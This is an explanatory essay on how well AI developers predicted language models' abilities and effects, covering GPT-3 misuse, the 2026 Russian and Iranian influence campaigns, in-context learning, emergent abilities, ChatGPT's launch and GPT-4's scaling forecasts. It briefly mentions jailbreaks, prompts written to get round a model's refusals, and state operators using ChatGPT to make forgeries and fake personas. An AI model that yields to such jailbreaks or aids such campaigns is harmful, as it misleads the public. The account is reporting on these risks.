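In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, as an online service. Customers sent their requests to the company's computers, so OpenAI could observe misuse directly. With GPT-2, it had only been able to look for signs of misuse on forums.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had included spam in its 2019 list of possible misuses, but it had not expected some of the uses it found and had expected others to be rarer. It had designed its rules and detection largely around risks such as misleading political content.

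OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, mistakenly assuming that misuse would resemble earlier influence operations, in which people had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to believe that short posts, which make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater danger.

### The 2026 influence campaigns

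On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one run from Russia and one apparently from Iran. In 2019 it had been unable to observe actors of this kind.

In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes how the Russian operators seem to have controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. One fake recording, in which a water company employee seemed to reveal that the government would cut off water to La Paz, drew an official denial from Bolivia, according to Johnson (2026) in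 *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian campaign came closer to what OpenAI had imagined in 2019. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitches to editors. They got almost 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked, viewed or answered.

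OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. These ratings measure the impact of the whole campaign, not ChatGPT's contribution to it. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

These campaigns included most of the misuses on the 2019 list: misleading articles, false identities and faked material for social media. In that sense the fear was about seven years early, and it was wrong about GPT-2 itself. It also seems to have been wrong, so far, about why language models would matter to propagandists. OpenAI had worried about deceptive text at scale, but the mass-produced comments failed, and the campaigns reached people through unwitting employees, real editors and a few well-targeted forgeries. However, these figures cover only the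 operators OpenAI catches on its own service, so they would not include a group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

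## In-context learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to translate or summarise, but the model could attempt both when prompted in the right way. This is in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. OpenAI's researchers had not designed this ability, but they predicted that it would improve in larger models and tested the prediction with GPT-3 in 2020. The general ability did improve, but they failed to foresee several of the skills that came with it.

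### A prompt with three examples

Suppose a user gives a base model these four lines:

> cheese = fromage
> bread = pain
> water = eau
> milk =

A good model continues with "lait", although the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. On its own, "milk =" could be followed by a price, a definition or a line of a recipe. The three finished lines make the French word far more likely than any of these.

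Examples can do this quickly. Suppose that 1% of the texts containing a line like "milk =" are English–French word lists, and that a line like "bread = pain" is 20 times as likely in such a list as in any other text. The odds that the text is a word list start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by 20. The probability rises from 1% to 17% after one example, 80% after two and 99% after three. These numbers are invented, and a model need not do this calculation explicitly, but anything that predicts text well has to behave roughly as if it did.

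Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it also contains one example, and few-shot if it contains several. For GPT-3, few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. The usual alternative in 2020 was fine-tuning, which used thousands of labelled examples for each task to change the model's weights. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the user has to supply the examples again in each new prompt.

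### Why predicting text can teach a task

Web pages often contain demonstrations of tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, lists translations found in the model's training data. In one, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says the French "parfum" is somewhat better. A model that can translate the word gives "parfum" a higher probability and so gets a lower loss. Training therefore improves translation when the text contains translations, question answering when it contains questions followed by answers, and summarization when it contains articles followed by summaries.

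A system that does one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A system that does many tasks needs p(output | input, task), and language can express the task, the input and the output. For example, an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation form a single piece of text, so predicting the last part amounts to translating. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict such outputs as well as possible. Real models never reach that ideal, and in early trials Radford and colleagues found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from direct training.

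In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism for in-context learning. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, networks whose "attention heads" let them use earlier words when predicting the next one. The mechanism involves two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each word a record of the word before it. When the model reaches a word that has occurred earlier, the second head, which the researchers called an induction head, finds the word whose record matches and makes that word more likely to come next. Once "Lee Sedol" has appeared in a text, for example, "Lee" makes "Sedol" more likely. Some induction heads also matched similar patterns, which might help a model continue a list of translations. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just when the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers showed that the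 heads caused much of this ability in small models by removing them, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

### From one neuron to a stated hypothesis

OpenAI had an early hint of this in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). They wanted to know whether it would also learn to tell praise from complaint, which was far from obvious for a network that worked one character at a time. It did, and it stored almost all of the information in one of its 4,096 units. That unit alone classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

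OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the team was "very surprised" by the result. When OpenAI announced it, the team already expected the same thing to happen in certain other large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. The network did worse on text unlike product reviews, and the team suggested training on a broader collection of text.

GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of text. In 2019 Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because this would help it predict the text. They tested GPT-2 on such tasks without any further training. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" after it, short for "too long; didn't read", which internet users often put before a summary. The results scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human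 summaries, compared with 15.0 without the hint, so GPT-2 had recognised the task. But it performed the task badly, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

GPT-2's translations were poor too. It scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. But Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte collection.

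In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls two reactions to these translations. The team was amazed that the model could pick up the pattern from five examples, and saw no reason why a larger one would not do it better. Other people saw that it translated very badly, and made the opposite forecast.

### The test at 175 billion parameters

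In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) state their hypothesis before they give their results. They reasoned that because loss falls smoothly as models grow, and in-context learning depends on absorbing many skills into the model's parameters, in-context learning might plausibly improve as strongly with scale. To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

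The hypothesis and the results were published together, so the paper cannot show which came first. But OpenAI had published the 2019 speculation more than a year earlier, and it is unlikely to have paid for a model this large without expecting a substantial gain. The researchers predicted only the direction of change and did not say in advance what any model would score on any task.

Their results supported it. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with several examples rose faster. The table gives five of the eight models' scores on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, and on addition with 50 examples in the prompt.

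| Parameters | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, several examples | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 78.1% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 79.1% | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 81.3% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 80.4% |

The previous best score on LAMBADA was 68%. Other researchers had recently pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 points on this test, and had argued that adding more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 points with them.

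The examples helped because they showed that the missing word must end the sentence. Without them, a language model has no indication of this and may choose a word that would continue the sentence. For GPT-2, the researchers had written a filter that banned certain common words. GPT-3 could infer the rule from examples, but the smallest model could not, and the same examples cut its accuracy by almost half. A single example reduced even GPT-3's score, to 72.5%, perhaps because one was too few to make the format clear.

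Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums. They searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

Results on other tasks were erratic, so the hypothesis, though right about the average, was little help in predicting performance on any one task. GPT-3 could remove stray punctuation from inside a word 67% of the time when given 100 examples, compared with 8% when given none. But it recovered fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

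Brown and colleagues could not say how much GPT-3 was learning these tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks it had learned during training. It must have learned French during training, since a few examples cannot teach a language. It probably did learn from the prompt how to remove punctuation from the middle of words, because that task is so artificial.

### Readers who were unimpressed

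Some readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing when it came out in 2020. One critic, who worked in machine learning, argued that it only extended a known trend and that on many tasks GPT-3's scores stopped improving with more examples while still well below those of fine-tuned models. The critic added that, in practical work, spending a few days preparing training data usually gave better results than any method without that data. The test results supported much of this criticism. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

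The critic had been very impressed by GPT-2's writing and was not sceptical of language models in general. But the critic may have been mistaken to compare GPT-3 with what a specialist could build in a few days, because most people with a small task would never build anything. For them, a mediocre result from a few lines of text was a large improvement.

The critic also thought that more scale was unlikely to close the gap on some tasks, such as WiC. Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings of that test without success. An outsider then closed half the gap to the fine-tuned models just by writing better prompts, so the earlier prompts were responsible for part of the model's apparent limitation.

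Even readers who admired the paper had been less confident than OpenAI that language models could be scaled up successfully. One had suspected a hidden catch and put the chance at about 60%, then raised it to 90% after seeing the results.

### Skills that OpenAI had not looked for

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on translation, trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic and scrambled words, but not on programming. In *Improving AI*, Amodei says that GPT-3's ability to write Python "really surprised" him. The programs were simple, and the model may have memorised much of what it wrote, but it could also handle new situations and produce code that did not exist online. OpenAI had not tried to collect code. Amodei estimates that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the text OpenAI had gathered from the web, and concluded that a model trained on much more Python would program much better.

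*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a talk in which Amodei gave further examples. During training, OpenAI found that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which the company had anticipated. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, and worried that a company might unknowingly build one that was very good at cyberattacks.

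These are recollections, and Amodei was running a competitor of OpenAI by then. But they fit the published paper, which contains no test of programming, and they resemble what happened with French in GPT-2. OpenAI's hypothesis was that a model would learn whatever tasks its training text demonstrated. To predict which skills it would learn, the researchers would have had to know which tasks were in the text and how much of each the model needed to learn it. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,600 years to finish the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on.

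Another skill, working through a problem in steps, took two years to find. If the examples in a prompt contain only questions and answers, the model has to produce its answer immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes as a form of in-context learning, the examples also contain the intermediate steps. Asked how many rolls are left after a baker makes 4 trays of 12 and sells 30, a model that imitates such examples first writes that 4 × 12 is 48, then that 48 − 30 is 18. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so it never has to do the whole calculation at once.

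Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the method, called chain-of-thought prompting, in January 2022. Giving Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM eight examples with written-out steps raised its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, from 18% to 57%. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the method could work without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 from 10% to 41% on the same problems, and from 18% to 79% on an easier set.

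This version of GPT-3 had received further training since 2020, so the original might not have done as well. But Kojima's sentence quadrupled the score without any change to the model's weights, so anyone who had tested that model only on plain questions would have greatly underestimated it. Developers later trained models to reason in steps without being asked.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

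In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. GPT-3's three-digit addition looks like an example.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that such jumps often come from giving credit only for fully correct answers. The effect grows with the length of the answer. For four digits the score is p⁴, where p is the chance of getting each digit right: 6% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.8 and 81% when p is 0.95. The slope of p⁴ is 4p³, or 0.5 at the first of these points and 3.4 at the last, so the same small improvement in the digits adds about seven times as much to the score at the end as at the beginning. (In real sums the digits are not independent, because a forgotten carry can spoil several.)

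Amodei gave a similar account on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model's success at addition seems to shoot up, but the probability it assigns to the right answer has long been climbing, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. On a test of 2,000 problems, a model would get about two right at one in 1,000 and almost certainly none at the earlier levels. A developer could therefore see the ability coming by recording the probabilities, but not by counting correct answers. Amodei still thought that models sometimes learn to code very abruptly, and said that nobody knew what happens inside a model when it learns to add.

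Schaeffer's argument makes sudden gains in ability less mysterious, but developers still need to forecast when a model will give fully correct answers, because users need those. To do so, a developer has to think of testing for an ability and choose the right smooth measure before the ability appears. Researchers have made progress on choosing measures, including with the proxy metrics proposed in 2026, but a better metric would not have led OpenAI to test GPT-3 on JavaScript.

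In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) explain the apparent jumps differently. They suspected that earlier studies had mistaken in-context learning for separate abilities, so they tried to measure models without it. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had called emergent, both with five examples in the prompt and with none. They included both base models and instruction-tuned models because they thought instruction tuning might let a model use in-context learning even without examples in the prompt.

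With no examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 showed a clear, unpredictable improvement on only two tasks. These tested the grammar of nonsense words and knowledge of Hinduism, neither of which requires reasoning. Changing the metric did not alter this conclusion. Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. They say in-context learning is predictable because smaller models also show it, though more weakly. That agrees with what Brown and colleagues found in 2020.

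One objection is that a base model may fail without examples because it does not recognise what the user wants. Brown and colleagues had called testing without examples "unfairly hard" in some cases for that reason. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by rewording the prompts and checking samples of the answers by hand, but performance without examples still depends on both recognising the task and being able to do it.

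Their conclusion about safety is harder to accept. They argue that without emergent reasoning there is no evidence that language models have hidden dangerous abilities. But a person who wants help with something harmful can put five examples in a prompt as easily as a researcher can, and the harm is the same whether the model's skill was emergent or came from in-context learning. OpenAI knew about in-context learning, had predicted its growth and had measured it on dozens of tasks, but still learned about the JavaScript websites from a tweet.

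## ChatGPT and the misjudged usefulness of an existing model

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT on a free web page and announced it with a blog post and a tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company called it a "low-key research preview". A million people had used it within five days. OpenAI's researchers knew fairly well what the underlying language model could do, because the company had finished training it early that year and already sold programmers access to similar ones, but they badly misjudged how many people would want to use the chatbot.

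### What was new

ChatGPT's underlying model came from GPT-3.5, a series of updated versions of GPT-3. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as if it were writing a quiz. In January 2022 OpenAI had released InstructGPT, which it had trained on human ratings to follow instructions. OpenAI (2022) explains in its launch post that it made ChatGPT by the same methods, with slightly different data:

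1. *Demonstrations.* Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, recast as dialogue, and trained the model to imitate them.
2. *Rankings.* Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, generated several alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them.
3. *Reward model.* OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, which gives any answer a score.
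4. *Reinforcement learning.* The chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI went through this process several times.

A reward model usually works much like the Elo ratings of Go players. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the trainers' choices. A ranking of four answers contains six such comparisons, so trainers can supply a lot of data without writing anything.

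ChatGPT added new dialogue data and a chat page to a mostly existing system. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and quicker to infer what a person wanted. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" and that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Few other people could have known this, because OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared (AIwire, 2022).

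### Lukewarm testers

OpenAI's tests of its chatbot before the launch gave confusing results. According to Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the head of the product, volunteers at the company first built specialised tools, such as a bot for meetings and one for coding. Each time, testers tried to use the tool for everything else the model could do, which suggested that people wanted a general assistant. But Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that when testers were given a general chatbot, they did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but found that it lacked the right data.

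Brockman was blunter in a February 2023 interview with Forbes, saying "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of the specialised versions, then went back to it in November after those failed to catch on inside the company.

Other members of the team remember the tests more favourably. Schulman told Heaven that testers had liked the product, and Liam Fedus, a researcher who worked on it, said the private trial had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Fedus recalls that about 10% of them, or roughly five people, used it every day. Two testers, both founders of companies, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team's accounts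 may differ because some members had in mind the average tester, who seemed indifferent, and others the few who used it heavily.

The sample was also small, and friends of AI researchers are not typical of the public. Even if OpenAI had chosen the 50 people at random, five daily users would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

The team had other reasons for doubt. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest, and Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model that had produced false research. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained. Schulman and Altman argued for an early release and prevailed. Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). But Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief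 research officer, recalls on the OpenAI Podcast that the decision was still open the night before.

### Guesses and preparations

OpenAI staff guessed how many people would use ChatGPT, though accounts of the guesses differ. The Verge describes a poll on the company's internal chat in which most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000. When somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. A November 2023 Atlantic article, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. These may have been two contests, or one that people remember differently. Over drinks the night before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes".

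All of these numbers became public after the event, and a company has some reason to tell the story of an accidental hit. OpenAI was raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. In the weeks after the launch, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to dampen the excitement. According to a New York Times article that Picciano reposted, he called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying that it had reached two million users.

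OpenAI's preparations are better evidence of what it expected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says on BG2Pod that it was free because it was meant to be a demonstration that the company would wind down after a month. He told The Verge that he would not have released it just before a holiday if he had known it would be important. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that it had come out. Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the public servers were running fairly inefficient code, although the research side had faster versions. Engineers hurried to move the faster code across once the servers were failing. OpenAI would presumably have done this before launch if it had expected a million users in a week.

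Users in Japan overwhelmed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, ten times the highest bet in the Atlantic's account and at least 20 times most of the guesses in The Verge's. The Verge reports over 30 million users after two months, whereas the Chinese technology site 极客公园, in *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), reports 100 million. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in autumn 2026.

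OpenAI continued to underestimate demand after seeing ChatGPT's initial popularity. In financial documents that Kahn obtained in January 2023, the company forecast revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024. By late 2024, The Verge was describing ChatGPT as a $4 billion business.

### What the developers missed

Heaven interviewed the researchers about three months after the launch, when they had had little time to improve their explanations. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to feel intuitive and gain a following, but not to become popular with the general public. Leike said the team did not understand why it was spreading. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, thought that people who work on these models all day forget how surprising the models are to everyone else.

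Brockman gives a similar explanation in the Stratechery interview, almost four years later. He says his "prediction error" was about whether people would love GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-4 since about August, and he says that whenever they get a new model, they see only the flaws in the old one. He did expect a language model to take off, but he thought it would be GPT-4, and he saw the November launch as a way to test the servers before then. This makes the launch sound more deliberate than it did in January 2023, when he told Kahn that it was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Both accounts could be true, since a company with low hopes for a product might still want to test its servers. On either account, the people judging the chatbot were comparing it with a better model that the public had never seen, while most of the public had nothing to compare it with.

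OpenAI's trials could not have corrected this error, because OpenAI recruited the testers itself. The number of users depends on how many people try a product and how many of them keep using it. A trial with friends can help a developer estimate how many will keep using the product, but not how many will try it, because the developer has invited everyone who takes part. (Brockman says OpenAI also had about 200 testers whom it had to pay.) OpenAI had to release the chatbot to find out whether strangers would show it to one another.

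Small errors in estimating daily growth compound quickly. If 10,000 people try a product on the first day and the total multiplies by 1.5 every day, about 50,000 people have tried it by the fifth day, which is the top of the range in the company's poll. If the total multiplies by 3.2 every day, about a million have. In this illustration, an error of about a factor of two in daily growth becomes an error of about a factor of 20 by the fifth day.

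The low forecast may also have increased demand. OpenAI could afford to offer ChatGPT for free because it expected few users and a short trial. Altman later put the computing cost at a few cents per conversation, which is little for 50,000 people but adds up to millions of dollars a month for a popular service. If OpenAI had foreseen the demand, it might well have charged for the chatbot or limited access, and fewer people would have used it.

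### Ability and uptake

OpenAI seems to have largely understood the model's abilities, even though it misjudged demand for ChatGPT. Companies often misjudge how well a product will sell, and a developer who cannot predict sales may still be able to predict whether a model can write an exploit or help to make a weapon. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, that rewording a question could change whether it knew the answer, that it was too wordy and that it guessed at unclear requests when it should have asked for clarification. Accuracy soon became one of the main complaints about it, and Turley still called it a problem two years later. The abilities that the public noticed when ChatGPT launched already existed, so the launch is not evidence of a sudden leap in what language models could do.

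But a model's effects depend on how many people use it as well as on what it can do. OpenAI prepared for the release using the same standards as for earlier models. Agarwal told Heaven that the team had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and safe enough. The team tested ChatGPT for harmful outputs and found only kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. This reasoning is sound for a single conversation. If one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, though, a hundred thousand conversations will probably include no such case, and a billion will include about a thousand. A large public also includes many more people trying to break the safeguards.

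Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's team was reviewing bad outputs, many of which came from jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The team had known before the launch that jailbreaks were possible, but Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned many known problems into critical ones. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and thought that OpenAI could have chosen some of its training data better if it had foreseen this.

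The largest effects were on other companies. Google declared a "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of as much as $10 billion in OpenAI. A New York Times article quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023) describes how the leaders of Silicon Valley's biggest firms made AI products their priority over the following year and set aside worries about safety. People who had planned for language models to arrive gradually had to deal with a race that no benchmark score had indicated was coming.

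Ability and usefulness are also harder to separate than the word "marketing" implies. Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect on ChatGPT. Working out what somebody means by a vague request is an ability too, and the standard benchmarks barely measured it. OpenAI's mistake was therefore partly technical, since it trusted tests that left out much of what its users would care about. It is hard to say how much of the mistake was technical, because OpenAI introduced the dialogue training, the chat page and the free access all at once.

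In 2022 ChatGPT gained a vast new audience with a model that had nearly the same benchmark scores as its predecessors, but a few years later much stronger models could leave many of the same users unmoved. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati report in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that usage used to surge whenever OpenAI improved the model behind ChatGPT, but that some employees later noticed a worrying change in how users reacted to the improvements. Brockman told Stratechery that people who use the chatbot in place of a search engine may not get much direct benefit from a more intelligent model.

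## GPT-4: what was predicted and what was found afterwards

GPT-4 was the stronger model that OpenAI's staff had in mind when they judged ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Its development is the best-documented case of a developer predicting a model's performance. OpenAI used only much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss and part of its score on a programming test, and later published both forecasts alongside the results. It published no forecast for the exam scores that made the model famous.

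### The loss

OpenAI made forecasts mainly because it could not tune GPT-4 the way developers tune small models, by training them many times with different settings and keeping whatever works. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that this is not feasible for such a large run, which Altman later said had cost more than $100 million. The team therefore looked for training methods that behave the same way at every size, and checked them by predicting the large run's results.

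The prediction used a scaling law with one more term than the simplest kind:

L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is the computation used in training, as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C = 1 for GPT-4. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation can remove. The constant a is the amount by which GPT-4's loss exceeds c, and b, a negative number, sets how quickly this excess shrinks as computation grows.

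Suppose that a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1 (invented values). A model with a millionth of GPT-4's computation then has a loss of 0.2 × 10^0.6 + 1, or 1.80. With a ten-thousandth the loss is 1.50, and for GPT-4 it is 1.20. A developer who left out c and fitted a simple power law to the two small models would predict 1.05 for GPT-4 instead of 1.20. For a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation, the same power law would give 0.88, which is impossible because it is below the floor of 1.

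OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. At GPT-4's price per unit of computation, the largest of these would have cost roughly $10,000. The team made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results from it, and tested it on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly on the curve.

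OpenAI is the only source for the date of the prediction, and it published a graph without stating the size of the error. But a curve with three constants leaves limited room for adjustment afterwards, and later work on scaling laws makes the result easy to believe.

### The programming test

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a measure that is easier to interpret than loss. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests.

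OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, for a group of problems at a time:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k).

E means the average over the group, and α and k are positive constants. If a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 3.91. Their average is 2.30, which corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. The ordinary average of the two pass rates, 26%, is much less sensitive to the harder problem.

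If α were 1 and k were 0.1, a model trained with a millionth of GPT-4's computation would have a value of 3.98, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2%. A model trained with a thousandth would reach 14%, and GPT-4 would reach 37%. A developer could calculate GPT-4's pass rate from the results of the two smaller models alone.

For the real forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a graph, was very accurate. The predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

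OpenAI does not explain that miss, but it mentions that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem. One such problem could greatly lower the typical pass rate for an easy group. If a model solves 24 problems 99% of the time and a 25th only 5% of the time, the group's typical pass rate drops from 99% to 88%.

The 15 problems that OpenAI set aside are a more serious limitation. OpenAI could fit the curve only if every small model solved every problem at least once in many attempts, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once small models sometimes succeed, but it gives no forecast for tasks they never solve, which are the ones where a large model might show a new ability.

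### A trend that reversed

In one published case, the trend among smaller models was misleading. In 2022, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, based on the odds rather than the outcome.

For example, a woman takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and she wins. The bet loses $88 on average, so taking it was the wrong decision even though she won. The prompt gives several solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, then asks about a case like this one. A model can wrongly learn from the examples that a good outcome means a good decision. Among models before GPT-4, the larger ones gave more wrong answers, apparently because they were better at picking up this rule.

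GPT-4 answered nearly all of the questions correctly. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than those models. OpenAI presents the result as evidence that some abilities are still hard to predict, and does not claim to have foreseen it.

### The exams

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, without training it specially for them. Where some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI repeated the exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. GPT-4 mostly scored far above GPT-3.5, but its results were very uneven.

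| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for entry to law school (120 to 180) | 149 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate study (130 to 170) | 154 | 169 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
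| Hard programming problems from LeetCode (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for teenagers, GPT-4 scored what a person would get on average by guessing every answer. The same model scored in the top 1% in the biology olympiad. It is hard to see how a forecast based on loss could have predicted both results.

The bar exam result attracted the most attention. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. The legal scholars Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz had already tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in December 2022 and predicted that a language model would soon pass it.

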